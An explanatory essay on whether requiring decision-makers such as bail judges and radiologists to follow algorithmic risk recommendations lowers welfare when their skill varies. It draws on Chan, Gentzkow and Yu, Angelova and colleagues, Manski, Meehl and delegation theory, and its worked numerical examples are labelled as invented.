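# Do strict rules to follow an algorithm reduce welfare when decision-makers differ in skill?

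## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Courts, hospitals and companies often give decision-makers an algorithm's advice on a case. The algorithm, usually a statistical formula fitted to past cases, turns the facts of the case into a risk score, and a cutoff turns the score into a recommendation such as "release" or "treat". In most of these settings, the decision-maker may override the recommendation, meaning depart from it. A mandate is a rule that requires everyone to follow the recommendation. Some overrides correct the algorithm's mistakes, and others add human mistakes. A mandate prevents both, so its effect depends on who overrides the algorithm and how well they do it.

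At bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic US city, the pretrial services agency gives the judge a short report on each defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces one of these reports. On scales from 1 to 6, the defendant scores 4 for the risk of a new arrest and 5 for the risk of failing to appear in court, and the recommendation is to release him on condition that he reports to the agency in person. Suppose the judge reads the description of the charges and detains him anyway. This disagreement is invented, but judges in that city often overrode their recommendations. She may have noticed something that the scores leave out, or she may still be thinking of another defendant, released last month, who went on to hurt somebody.

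In a hypothetical case, a patient comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. Software that reads the chest X-ray estimates a low chance of pneumonia and recommends no antibiotics, but the radiologist thinks she sees a faint shadow and diagnoses pneumonia. If she is right, following the software's recommendation would have sent home a patient with a dangerous infection. If she is wrong, the patient takes antibiotics unnecessarily. The case has to be hypothetical because *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) studies radiologists who had no algorithm to disagree with, which affects how far its results apply.

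### Where the claim comes from

Angelova and colleagues wrote in their introduction that recent work shows that "strict guidelines can reduce welfare when there is variation in human ability", citing three studies, by Currie and MacLeod, by Rambachan, and by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu. They were commenting on their own finding that about 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 90% did worse.

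The word "can" makes the sentence a claim about what is possible, not about the average effect of mandates. According to the same paragraph, most decision-makers may do better by strictly following the algorithm. The word "guidelines" is also broad. Chan and colleagues studied radiologists and pneumonia, and the uniform rules they considered were about when a human reader should diagnose it. Currie and MacLeod studied doctors who treat depression. Of the three, only Rambachan, who studied judges and pretrial release, asked what would happen if an algorithm took over the decisions. The sentence is therefore not an established result about algorithmic mandates.

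"Welfare" means the social value of the decisions. Most of these studies count two kinds of error, weight each by how much harm it does, and measure welfare as the negative of the total.

### Errors, skill and thresholds

A false positive is a case that the decision-maker treats as having the condition when it does not, such as a patient who gets antibiotics without having pneumonia, or a jailed defendant who would have come to court and committed no crime if released. A false negative is a case that the decision-maker treats as not having the condition when it does, such as a patient sent home with pneumonia or a released defendant who does not come to court. True positives and true negatives are the cases that the decision-maker gets right.

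Two rates summarise a person's record. The true positive rate is the share of the sick whom she flags, or TP / (TP + FN), where the letters stand for the number of true positives and false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of the healthy whom she flags, FP / (FP + TN). Here are invented figures for two radiologists who each read the X-rays of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. (That is close to the 5.1% that Chan and colleagues estimate for their own data.)

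| Reader and threshold | Sick patients flagged, of 50 | Healthy patients flagged, of 950 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, high threshold | 40 | 95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Reader A, low threshold | 45 | 190 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Reader B, high threshold | 30 | 95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Reader B, low threshold | 35 | 190 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

We can think of each reader as ranking the images from least to most suspicious, then choosing a threshold, the point in the ranking at which she starts to call pneumonia. If A lowers her threshold, she catches five more sick patients and treats 95 more healthy ones. Her receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots her true positive rate on the vertical axis against her false positive rate on the horizontal axis at every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where she flags nobody, to the top right, where she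 flags everybody. Someone who ignored the images and flagged patients at random would move along the diagonal between those corners, so a reader who learns anything from an X-ray and uses it sensibly has a curve above the diagonal.

A person's skill is the curve they are on. A's curve lies above B's, so A can match any false positive rate B chooses and catch more pneumonia. Using an idea from the statistician David Blackwell, Chan and colleagues define A as at least as skilled as B if B's impressions of the images are what you would get by adding random noise to A's. This is equivalent to A's curve never falling below B's. Curves can also cross, for instance when one reader is better at clearing healthy patients and another at spotting sick ones, and then neither reader is more skilled than the other.

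Where a person stands on her curve depends on her preferences, meaning the weights she puts on the two errors. In the table, moving from the high to the low threshold prevents 5 misses and adds 95 needless treatments. A reader will prefer the low threshold if she thinks a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, and the high one if she thinks it is less bad than that. Two readers can therefore prefer different thresholds even if they rank every image identically.

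If one doctor treats 9% of her patients and another treats 12%, the gap could come from preferences, skill or both. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research attributed such gaps entirely to preferences. If that were right, then among doctors who see similar patients, those who diagnose more should miss fewer cases, since they would all be on the same curve. But the radiologists in Chan and colleagues' data who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. The distinction matters for policy because a uniform guideline may help where people differ in preferences but backfire where they differ in skill.

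An algorithm also has a curve, because changing the cutoff on its risk score changes both rates. The recommendation the judge sees is one point on that curve, which the system's designer chose. A judge may therefore override it for two different reasons. She may accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants but want to detain from a lower score upwards, without claiming to predict better than the algorithm does. Or she may think the algorithm has ranked this defendant wrongly, and only this kind of override tests her skill.

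### Private information and the broken leg

A judge can rank defendants differently from the algorithm for two reasons. She may weigh the same facts differently, for example by treating parole status as a worse sign than the formula does. Or she may have private information, which is anything the human can observe and the algorithm cannot. In the bail reports that Angelova and colleagues describe, the detailed charges and the defendant's address and race count as private information, even though they are printed in the report, because the formula doesn't use them. A pretrial officer's notes flagging an aggravating circumstance count for the same reason.

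Private information can be predictive, like the officer's note, or it can be noise. Angelova and colleagues mention features of a defendant's appearance and whether the local football team won that week as examples of noise. A person who acts on noise may well mistake it for insight.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert's judgement or a formula predicts better when both have the same data and the question has a short list of possible answers. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts this history. The earliest evidence Meehl found came from parole in Illinois in the 1920s, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each favourable factor he had, out of a possible 21. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men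 with fewer than five.

Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for letting people override a formula. Suppose an actuarial table shows that a certain Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table's forecast won't change because it doesn't include injuries. The broken leg is a pure example of predictive private information, and every argument for overrides relies on something like it. Meehl granted that clinicians might be good at noticing such things, but replied that one should then count how often they are right when they say "this one is different", and ignore them if they are right less often than the table.

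Later counts mostly favoured the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Recht's summary, the two methods were about equally accurate in 48% of the 136 comparisons, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%.

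Recht thinks that this result was close to inevitable, and his reasoning is short enough to give. Take all the people who share the same recorded facts, and let q be the fraction of them who go on to reoffend. A forecaster who has only those facts must give all of them the same forecast p. If S(p, 1) is the penalty for forecasting p when a person reoffends and S(p, 0) the penalty when he does not, the average penalty for the group is

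q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

The p that minimizes this depends only on q and the penalty rule. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the best p is q, the group's past rate. So once everyone agrees to score by averages and to use the same data, the best forecast is the past rate, provided that the future resembles the past. The formula gives that rate.

The argument does not apply to the broken-leg case, because a person who can see the leg has data that the table lacks. It also doesn't show how clinicians differ from one another, since a few could be very good even if the average is poor. Meehl was comparing the expert with the formula, whereas the judge at the bail hearing has the formula's output. Recht adds that Meehl never wanted to do away with clinicians.

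How much judges use private information is a separate, empirical question. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) links it to an old dispute in law between rules, which fix the result in advance, and standards, which leave room for judgement. The researchers trained a separate model on each judge's decisions and found that small formulas based on recorded facts could account for most of what the judges did, though the formulas sometimes differed a lot between judges. This suggests that judges in ordinary cases rarely know a decisive fact that the formula lacks, but they may still know one in the few cases where an override would matter most.

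### The outcomes that nobody sees

Meehl's advice to keep count is hard to follow in both of the opening cases because the outcome is visible only for cases decided one way. This is called the selective labels problem. When a judge releases one of two defendants with identical scores and he misses his hearing, the court learns that the release was a false negative. But if she detains the other, the court cannot learn whether he would have come back. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* describes a man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial, and no file can show what he would have done if released.

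It is hard to compare people with algorithms when we can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants, and the judge released 60 of them, of whom 9 got into trouble. The algorithm's failure rate would be 9% if none of the 40 detained defendants would have misbehaved, and 49% if all of them would have. Assuming that the 40 are just like the 60 doesn't solve the problem, because if the judge has any skill, she detained the worse risks. The assumption therefore rules out the skill that the comparison is supposed to measure. When Angelova and colleagues applied the two extreme assumptions to their own data, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere between 0% and 98%.

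With pneumonia, by contrast, false positives stay hidden, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether she ever had the disease. False negatives become visible when an untreated patient returns. Chan and colleagues count a false negative when the patient is diagnosed with pneumonia within ten days of the first X-ray.

Researchers usually address this problem by studying settings with quasi-random assignment, where cases reach decision-makers effectively at random. In the hospitals that Chan and colleagues studied, the X-ray typically goes to whichever radiologist is on call. Each decision-maker then sees much the same mix of cases, so the defendants a lenient judge releases give some idea of how those a strict judge detains would have behaved if released. Researchers extrapolate from the pattern across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everybody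 in a given range of scores. The reliability of this extrapolation depends on how widely the real judges vary in leniency.

### Four kinds of strict guideline

Most risk tools in the public sector are advisory, though discussions of them often neglect this, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Judges do depart from the tools' advice. In one experiment that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, judges who received a pretrial risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. In Virginia, following a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges systematically deviated from it. Full discretion means that everyone sees the recommendation and may override it freely, while selective discretion allows overrides only by some people or in some cases. Pretrial officers in the city that Angelova and colleagues study have a form of selective discretion. They may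 recommend a departure from the algorithm in specified situations if a supervisor approves, and they do so in about 8% of cases.

On the strict side, people use the phrase "strict guideline" for at least four different arrangements.

Under a fixed threshold, everyone acts at the same point, for example by treating whenever the chance of pneumonia seems higher than a set figure. The decision-maker still ranks the cases herself, with her own private information and her own mistakes. She gives up only the choice of which point on her own curve to use. The uniform rules that Chan and colleagues examined are of this type.

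A restricted list of options limits the actions a decision-maker can take. For example, a doctor may diagnose as she likes but must prescribe from an approved set of drugs. The list harms only patients who need something that isn't on it and whose doctor would recognize that.

A compulsory recommendation is a mandate in the strict sense. It replaces the human's ranking with the algorithm's and her threshold with the designer's cutoff. Reader B in the table shows how this differs from a fixed threshold, which leaves her on her own low curve, perhaps at a worse point than the one she would have picked. A mandate moves her to the algorithm's curve, which may be much higher. Evidence that a fixed threshold does harm is therefore weak evidence against a mandate.

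Full automation removes the human decision-maker. In theory, it produces the same decisions as a mandate with perfect compliance, but someone still has to collect the facts the formula uses. The bail tool in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, for example, was used until early 2020, when the pandemic ended the agency's in-person interviews. On welfare, Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* quotes Rambachan as saying that replacing judges altogether "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective".

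## When a mandate lowers welfare: the argument step by step

The remark that strict guidelines can reduce welfare is the conclusion of an argument with four premises.

1. Decision-makers differ in skill.
2. Some of them do better than the algorithm when they override it.
3. A mandate stops those people from overriding.
4. The loss of their overrides does more harm than the mandate prevents elsewhere.

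Differences in skill don't by themselves show that a mandate lowers welfare. Ten judges can differ greatly in skill and all do worse than the algorithm, in which case a mandate would improve every judge's decisions. Even if some judges beat the algorithm, a mandate could still raise welfare, because their good overrides may be few compared with their colleagues' bad ones. Nor does the argument require differences in skill, since a mandate would also do harm if all the judges were equally skilled and beat the algorithm.

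A mandate also may not stop skilled people from using what they know. Some will ignore it, and others may be able to record what they know before the algorithm calculates its score. A radiologist, for example, could enter a faint shadow she has seen so that the software takes it into account. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) cites a report by Andrew McAfee in the *Harvard Business Review* that algorithms usually improve when experts' opinions are included as data, whereas experts who see the algorithm's suggestion and then decide often do worse than the algorithm alone. A mandate that applied after experts had entered their opinions would waste much less private information.

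### Two comparisons

Whether a mandate does more harm than good depends on the decisions it replaces. A person's gain over the algorithm, g, is the average welfare per case when she sees the recommendation and may override it, minus the average welfare when the algorithm decides the same cases. Even someone with a positive g makes some bad overrides. Suppose a judge overrides 15 recommendations in 100 cases, correcting nine errors and adding six. If all errors count equally, her gain is three errors avoided per 100 cases.

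Let W be welfare per case under the mandate, and let w be the share of all cases that a given person decides. Welfare under full discretion is then

W + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ.

The mandate is therefore worse than full discretion only if the average of g, weighted by caseload, is positive.

Under selective discretion, the people who must comply add nothing to the sum, so welfare is W plus the w·g terms of the people who remain free. The mandate yields lower welfare than selective discretion if the authority that sets the rule can identify any group whose average g is positive, however badly everyone else does. The group can be defined by person, by kind of case, or by both. The authority has to identify the group because if it frees people at random, it can expect only the overall average of g from them.

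If g were the same for every person and every kind of case, the best rule would be either a mandate for everyone or full discretion for everyone, and selective discretion would add nothing. When some people have a positive g and others a negative one, an authority that can tell them apart does better with selective discretion than with either blanket rule. So differences in skill count against full discretion as much as against a mandate. Angelova and colleagues seem to have had this in mind, because they go on to say in the same sentence that such settings need "more nuanced policies".

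### Ten judges

Suppose a court has ten judges who hear equal numbers of cases. We can measure g in percentage points of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, and compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, as Angelova and colleagues do. If a judge releases as many people as the algorithm would and three fewer of them misbehave, then three more of the people she releases are harmless, so three fewer harmless people are jailed. Both kinds of error fall, so we can call her decisions better without deciding how bad one error is compared with the other.

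Suppose the algorithm alone would lead to misconduct in 15% of cases. In the first court, nine judges add 3 percentage points to this rate and one removes 3. (The nine-to-one split is about what Angelova and colleagues found, but the effect sizes are invented.) In the second court, four judges add 2 points and six remove 2.

| Misconduct rate under each rule | Full discretion | Mandate | Only the better judges may override |
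|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges add 3 points, one removes 3 | 17.4% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Four judges add 2 points, six remove 2 | 14.6% | 15.0% | 13.8% |

In the first court the average g is (9 × −3 + 3) / 10, or −2.4, so the mandate saves 2.4 points compared with full discretion. Exempting the one good judge saves 2.7. The mandate therefore lowers welfare in this court only in comparison with that exemption, and it still achieves eight-ninths of the exemption's saving. Gaining the other 0.3 points requires choosing the right judge, since exempting one of the other nine would reduce the mandate's saving by 0.3 points. In the second court the average g is +0.4, so the mandate does 0.4 points worse than full discretion, and it does 1.2 points worse than a rule that exempts only the six better judges.

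For full discretion to beat the mandate in the first court, the good judge would have to outweigh her nine colleagues. With equal caseloads, she would have to reduce misconduct by more than 27 points from its level under the algorithm. That level is only 15 points, so she couldn't do this even with perfect foresight. Otherwise, she would have to hear more than half of all the cases. So when nine in ten decision-makers do clearly worse than the algorithm, the case against a mandate nearly always has to be a case for selective discretion.

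The example compares each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, but a real mandate would also impose the designer's cutoff. A judge might rank defendants better than the algorithm and still jail far too many of them. Her g would be positive at her own release rate, yet the mandate could improve welfare by releasing more people. To count that effect, we have to put weights on the two errors after all, and people who disagree about the weights may disagree about whether the mandate helped.

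### Knowing more and judging worse

The economist Charles Manski has worked out what makes a person's g positive or negative in the case of doctors and clinical practice guidelines. These guidelines aren't algorithmic mandates, because panels of experts write them, although some rely on risk calculators. They are officially advice, but Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, points out that insurers may refuse to pay for care that departs from a guideline, and that a doctor who followed one has a defence if a patient sues. Medical writers regularly urge doctors to comply, in the belief that compliance is better for society than leaving doctors to decide. Manski (2017), in *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement*, replied that "there is no welfare analysis that supports this belief".

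He starts with an ideal doctor who knows the true probability of illness for every kind of patient she can distinguish, and who wants what is best for the patient. Let P be that probability, B the benefit of treating a sick patient, and C the harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment is worthwhile if P × B is greater than (1 − P) × C, which is the same as P being greater than C / (B + C). If treating a sick patient gains 19 units of welfare and treating a healthy one loses 1, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

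A guideline usually uses fewer facts about a patient than the doctor can see. Suppose 100 patients are identical on the facts the guideline uses and have an average risk of 4%. The guideline recommends treating none of them. The doctor can see another sign that splits them into 50 patients with a 7% risk and 50 with a 1% risk. If she treats the 50 at higher risk, she gains 50 × (0.07 × 19 − 0.93), or 20 units. A guideline that also used the sign could only match her. Manski shows more generally that following a guideline can never beat an ideal doctor and may do worse, provided that one patient's treatment doesn't affect others. He sets infectious diseases aside for that reason, and notes that guidelines may have other uses where resources are short.

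Real doctors misread signs, so suppose that ours puts each patient in the correct half with probability q. Treating all 50 low-risk patients would lose 40 units, so her expected gain over the guideline is 20q − 40(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above two-thirds. At q = 0.9 she gains 14 units per 100 patients. At q = 0.6 she loses 4, even though she has more information than the guideline and reads it better than chance. These figures are invented, but they show how one doctor can do better than the guideline while another with the same extra information does worse. Showing that the algorithm has missed something is therefore not enough to show that a mandate lowers welfare.

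Psychologists have long found that clinicians rarely predict better than a formula, even when they have extra information. Manski accepts this but doubts that it settles the question of welfare. Most of the studies scored yes-or-no predictions. If errors in both directions count equally, a forecaster who answers "no" reveals only that she puts the chance of illness below a half. Our doctor would answer "no" for both the patients at 1% and those at 7%, so we couldn't learn from her answers whether she can tell the two groups apart, as she must to decide whom to treat. The studies also didn't test whether doctors or guidelines better account for how much a patient minds the disease or the side effects, which determines B and C.

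Manski's real example is breast cancer. The US National Cancer Institute's risk calculator uses eight facts about a woman, including her age, her biopsies and how many of her close relatives have had the disease. It leaves out heavy drinking and cancer among more distant relatives. One guideline recommends annual check-ups if the calculated five-year risk is below 1.7% and a more aggressive option if it is higher. A doctor could consider more facts and vary the threshold with the patient's wishes, but she could do both badly. As far as Manski knew in 2018, nobody had established whether patients fare better under the guideline or under their doctors' judgement.

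His argument is about the burden of proof, and it applies to discretion as well as mandates, because defending either one requires the welfare analysis he found missing. It does show that a formula's better average accuracy isn't enough to justify a mandate.

Manski (2014), in *The value of variation in clinical practice under uncertainty*, gives a separate argument against uniformity that doesn't depend on skill. When nobody knows which of two treatments is better, giving everyone the same one risks giving the whole population the worse one. Manski argues that treating similar patients differently may then be wiser, because it limits the damage and lets doctors compare the results. Mandates in court may have the same drawback. If every judge detains everyone above the cutoff, the court never learns whether the cutoff is too low. But Manski's remedy is to assign treatments at random, not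 to let each doctor follow her habits. A court could keep the mandate and still learn whether the cutoff is too low by releasing a few randomly chosen defendants just above it.

### When the better-informed person wants something else

Manski's doctor has the right goal but may misjudge which action would achieve it. Economists who study delegation usually begin with the opposite case, in which an agent knows the right action but prefers a slightly different one. Bengt Holmström posed this problem in 1977 and again in *On The Theory of Delegation*. A principal, such as a hospital, can't observe the facts and doesn't pay the agent according to results. It can only decide which actions to permit, and the agent then picks his favourite among them.

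Suppose the right dose of a drug for a patient is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 milligrams. Only the doctor can tell what the right dose is, and he prefers to give somewhat more than the hospital thinks is right. Harm is the square of the gap between the dose given and the right dose. The table shows average harm under three rules, with the cap set at its best level for each doctor.

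| Doctor's preferred excess | Free choice | Fixed dose of 50 mg | Free choice up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 400 | 833 | 293 (cap of 80 mg) |
| 40 mg | 1,600 | 833 | 747 (cap of 60 mg) |

The average loss is the square of the doctor's bias under free choice. Under a fixed dose, it is the variance of the right dose, which measures the hospital's uncertainty. So the hospital should prefer free choice to a fixed dose if the bias is below about 29 milligrams. In each row, a cap gives a lower average loss than either. For the first doctor, the cap of 80 changes the dose only for patients who need more than 60, and those patients need 80 on average.

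Suppose software narrows the right dose for each patient to a range 40 milligrams wide. By the same arithmetic, giving each patient the middle of their range produces a loss of only 133, so the hospital should prefer this rule to free choice even for the doctor with the smaller bias. The case for discretion depends on what the human knows beyond the recommendation, and it weakens as the algorithm improves.

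This research produced two rules of thumb. A principal should leave more to the agent when the principal is more uncertain about what to do (the "uncertainty principle") and when their aims are closer (the "ally principle"). Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that both rules can fail when the facts can take only a limited number of values. A simple range of permitted actions is not always best either, but Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that it is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

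The gain g may also depend on the rule. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that giving subordinates more authority encourages initiative but reduces their superior's control. A judge who can't act on what she learns has less reason to ask the defendant another question, so a measurement of her g under one rule may not hold under another.

### Letting a biased expert choose within limits

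Frankel's model comes closer to the situation of a judge with a risk score, because the principal has some information of its own. A firm must hire a fixed share of its applicants. It sees everyone's test result, while the hiring manager also sees how each interview went. Both want good applicants, but the manager also has a personal bias for or against each one, perhaps because she likes friendly people. If the firm hires strictly by test score, it misses good applicants with low scores, whom Frankel calls "diamonds in the rough", but if it lets the manager choose freely, she will hire some people because of her bias.

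How much should the firm trust her? Take two applicants with the same test score, and suppose that the manager values one of them a full unit more than the other. When quality, test results, interview impressions and biases all follow independent bell curves around their averages, the firm should expect the one she prefers to be better by

η / (η + σ²)

of a unit. Here η is the variance in her estimates of quality that comes from the interviews, and σ² is the variance of her biases. If the two are equal, the firm should believe half of what her preference suggests. If her biases vary three times as much as her estimates, it should believe a quarter.

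The firm's best policy is to let her choose but make the test count for more than she would like. It can fix the proportion she hires at each score level. In Frankel's illustration, she hires nobody who scored below 25 out of 100, 10% of those between 25 and 50, 25% of the next group and 50% of the top group. Or it can require the people she hires to have an average score of at least, for example, 70 and leave the rest to her. She may then hire someone who scored 40 but impressed her greatly, as long as she hires enough high scorers to keep the average up. A court could try capping the average risk score of the defendants a judge releases.

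The limit should be tighter the more biased or less informed the manager is. It becomes a mandate to hire strictly by test score only in extreme cases: when she learns nothing from interviews, her bias swamps everything she learns, or the test is perfect. In this model, a mandate is therefore never quite the best policy for a real manager.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the model's bell curves ensure that the manager's favourites are better on average than other applicants with the same score. Frankel also considers what happens without this assumption. If the manager's favourites were worse, the firm would do better to pick at random among applicants with equal scores. For the many judges in Angelova and colleagues' data whose overrides were no better than random, a mandate may well be the best available rule. The model can still allow for some overconfidence, because,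 as Frankel notes, a manager who thinks her interviews reveal more than they do behaves just like a biased one.

So far the firm has known how good its manager is, but often it doesn't. If she wants to hire more people with low scores, the firm can't tell whether she noticed something in the interviews, in which case it should let her, or simply likes those people. Frankel finds that if the firm knows how well informed its managers are and is unsure only about their biases, it should hold them all to the same average score. If it is unsure how much they know, it may do better to set a minimum average and let them exceed it. Managers who know little and have little bias will then choose to hire above the minimum. Those who go right down to the minimum include both the best informed and the most biased, so the firm can't identify its skilled managers by seeing who uses the most freedom.

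Decision-makers could instead choose how much discretion they get. Kováč and Krähmer (2013), in *Optimal Sequential Delegation*, study an agent who privately knows how well he can interpret the information he will receive. The principal offers him several sets of permitted actions. The agent picks a set before the information arrives and an action from that set afterwards. Under some conditions, this works better than giving everyone the same set. But it relies on people knowing how good they are, and a judge who mistakes noise for insight would ask for more freedom than she should have.

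## Why one threshold for all can do harm

In the dosing and hiring models, the principal usually sets one limit for everybody. When decision-makers differ in skill, a limit that suits one may be wrong for another. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu showed why this happens and estimated how much it matters for radiologists diagnosing pneumonia.

### More diagnoses and more misses

Chan and colleagues began with 5.5 million chest X-rays taken in emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between October 1999 and September 2015. They excluded patients with another emergency X-ray in the previous 30 days, radiologists with fewer than 100 cases, and some incomplete records. That left 4.66 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

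A patient counts as diagnosed if the records show pneumonia within 12 hours before or after the X-ray order. Almost 93% of these patients received a suitable antibiotic within five days. A miss is a false negative discovered within ten days. An emergency physician orders the X-ray and chooses the treatment after reading the report, so the radiologist does not decide alone. But because assignment to radiologists is quasi-random, differences between their results still show how much the radiologist matters.

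Some patients had an X-ray for another reason, such as a broken rib, and even a poor radiologist would be unlikely to diagnose them with pneumonia. The researchers estimated that these patients made up about a third of cases and adjusted for them. They also adjusted for the 2.6% of undiagnosed patients who seem to have developed pneumonia after the X-ray. After these adjustments, the radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates diagnoses 8.9% of patients with pneumonia, and the one at the 90th diagnoses 12.3%. The miss rate (the share of all patients who go home with undiagnosed pneumonia) ranges from 0.2% to 1.8% between the same percentiles.

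If all radiologists had the same skill, one who diagnosed pneumonia in 100 more patients than a colleague would miss between 0 and 100 fewer cases, depending on how many of the extra patients had it. In the VHA data, every 100 extra diagnoses came with about 29 extra misses (standard error 3). Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the share of patients whose pneumonia was missed was 0.7 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th.

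Differences in patients don't seem to explain why radiologists who diagnose more also miss more. *The role of diagnostic skill*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, points out that a radiologist who received sicker patients would both diagnose more and miss more, even if she were as skilled as her colleagues. To check this, the researchers collected 77 facts about each case, including the patient's pulse, earlier illnesses and white blood cell count. These facts strongly predicted whether a patient received a diagnosis, but did little to predict whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed a lot. Some imbalance remained, so the researchers repeated the analysis in 44 of the 104 VHA areas, where they could find no difference in age between different radiologists' patients. The other characteristics were much better balanced there too, and the number of extra misses per 100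 extra diagnoses rose to 34.

### Why a weaker reader should diagnose more

Radiologists who diagnose a lot may not be careless, and it may be a mistake for them to diagnose less, as an invented example shows. Two radiologists each read the X-rays of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. We can score how suspicious each image looks to them. Among healthy patients, these scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among sick patients, the curve has the same shape, but its mean is 2 for the skilled radiologist and 1 for the less skilled one, who therefore finds it harder to tell the two groups apart. Both radiologists think a miss is 6.7 times as bad as a needless diagnosis.

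By the same rule as for Manski's ideal doctor, diagnosis is the better choice when the chance of pneumonia is above 1/7.7, or about 13%. For a reader whose two curves are d apart, the impression that corresponds to this probability is

t = d/2 + ln(0.9 / (0.1 × 6.7)) / d.

This gives a threshold of 1.15 for the skilled reader and 0.80 for the less skilled one. The table shows the results at those thresholds, and the results if a hospital makes the less skilled reader diagnose only as many patients as her colleague does. Cost is the sum of needless diagnoses and 6.7 times the number of misses, divided by 1,000 and calculated from unrounded numbers.

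| Reader | Patients diagnosed | Sick patients missed, of 100 | Healthy patients diagnosed, of 900 | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, best threshold | 193 | 20 | 113 | 0.245 |
| Less skilled, best threshold | 250 | 42 | 192 | 0.473 |
| Less skilled, held to 193 diagnoses | 193 | 50 | 143 | 0.478 |

The less skilled reader diagnoses 25% of her patients, compared with 19% for the skilled reader, yet the less skilled reader misses twice as many cases. Both are doing the best they can with what they see. The less skilled reader is unsure about more patients, and because missing a case is so harmful, she should treat many of those patients. In *Missed diagnoses*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Gentzkow says that it takes "a very good doctor to know when not to do things".

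If the hospital holds her to 193 diagnoses, 49 fewer healthy people get needless antibiotics, but eight more people go home with pneumonia. Those eight misses do as much harm as about 54 needless diagnoses, so the rule does more harm than good. It adds only about 1% to the total harm from her errors, because most of the patients whose treatment changes are close to her threshold, where treating and not treating were almost equally good. The difference between the two readers in harm from errors is more than 40 times as large as the harm the rule adds. The best single diagnosis rate for both readers would be about 21%, and it would raise the average harm from their errors by only about 0.5%.

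A uniform rule causes the loss only if it fixes the share of patients each reader must diagnose, or equivalently the point in her ranking of patients where she must stop. The common threshold that Chan and colleagues simulate is a rule of this kind. If the hospital instead told both readers to diagnose whenever they think the chance of pneumonia is above 13%, nothing would change, because they already do this. They would still diagnose different numbers of patients.

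As skill improves from zero, the best diagnosis rate first rises and then falls. Someone who learned nothing from the images should diagnose nobody, because the loss would be 0.67 per patient, compared with 0.90 if she diagnosed everybody. The pattern could be different if the disease were more common or a miss less serious. An authority that wanted to adjust people's thresholds for skill would need to know whether to raise or lower them.

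### How skilled the radiologists were

To measure skill, the researchers needed each radiologist's hidden false positives as well as her misses. They worked out the false positives from the random assignment of patients. If every radiologist sees the same mix of patients, the same share of each one's patients must have pneumonia, and the researchers put that share at 5.1%. For example, a radiologist who reads 1,000 X-rays, makes 100 diagnoses and misses ten cases has about 51 patients with pneumonia. She must have caught about 41 of them, so about 59 of her diagnoses are false positives.

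The 5.1% comes from the researchers' model. Without the model, the data show only that the share is between 1.5% and 7.4%. A radiologist who both diagnoses more and misses more than a colleague is less skilled whatever the true share is, assuming that one of the two must be more skilled. But other pairs can't be ranked this way. Chan and colleagues write in the published version of the study that skill and preferences "may be partially identified" from such data, so putting a number on every radiologist's skill takes further assumptions.

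In the model, each patient has a hidden level of illness that follows a bell curve, and those above a cutoff ν have pneumonia. The radiologist sees a signal that also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of α with the patient's true level. A correlation of 1 would be perfect skill, and 0 would be no skill at all. She knows her own α and chooses the threshold with the lowest expected cost, given how many times worse she considers a miss than a needless diagnosis. Call that ratio β. Her best threshold is

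τ = (ν − √(1 − α²) × z) / α,

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share β/(1 + β) of the curve below it.

The average radiologist's signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the patient's true state. The correlation ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists acted as if a miss was 6.71 times as bad as a needless diagnosis, and this ratio ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th. The average ratio is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 1.7.

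With these estimates and the average cost ratio, the formula implies that a radiologist with a correlation of 0.76 should diagnose about 11.8% of the patients at risk, and one with a correlation of 0.93 about 9.5%. For most of these radiologists, less skill means they should diagnose more patients. The relationship reverses only below a correlation of about 0.72, which is slightly below the 10th percentile.

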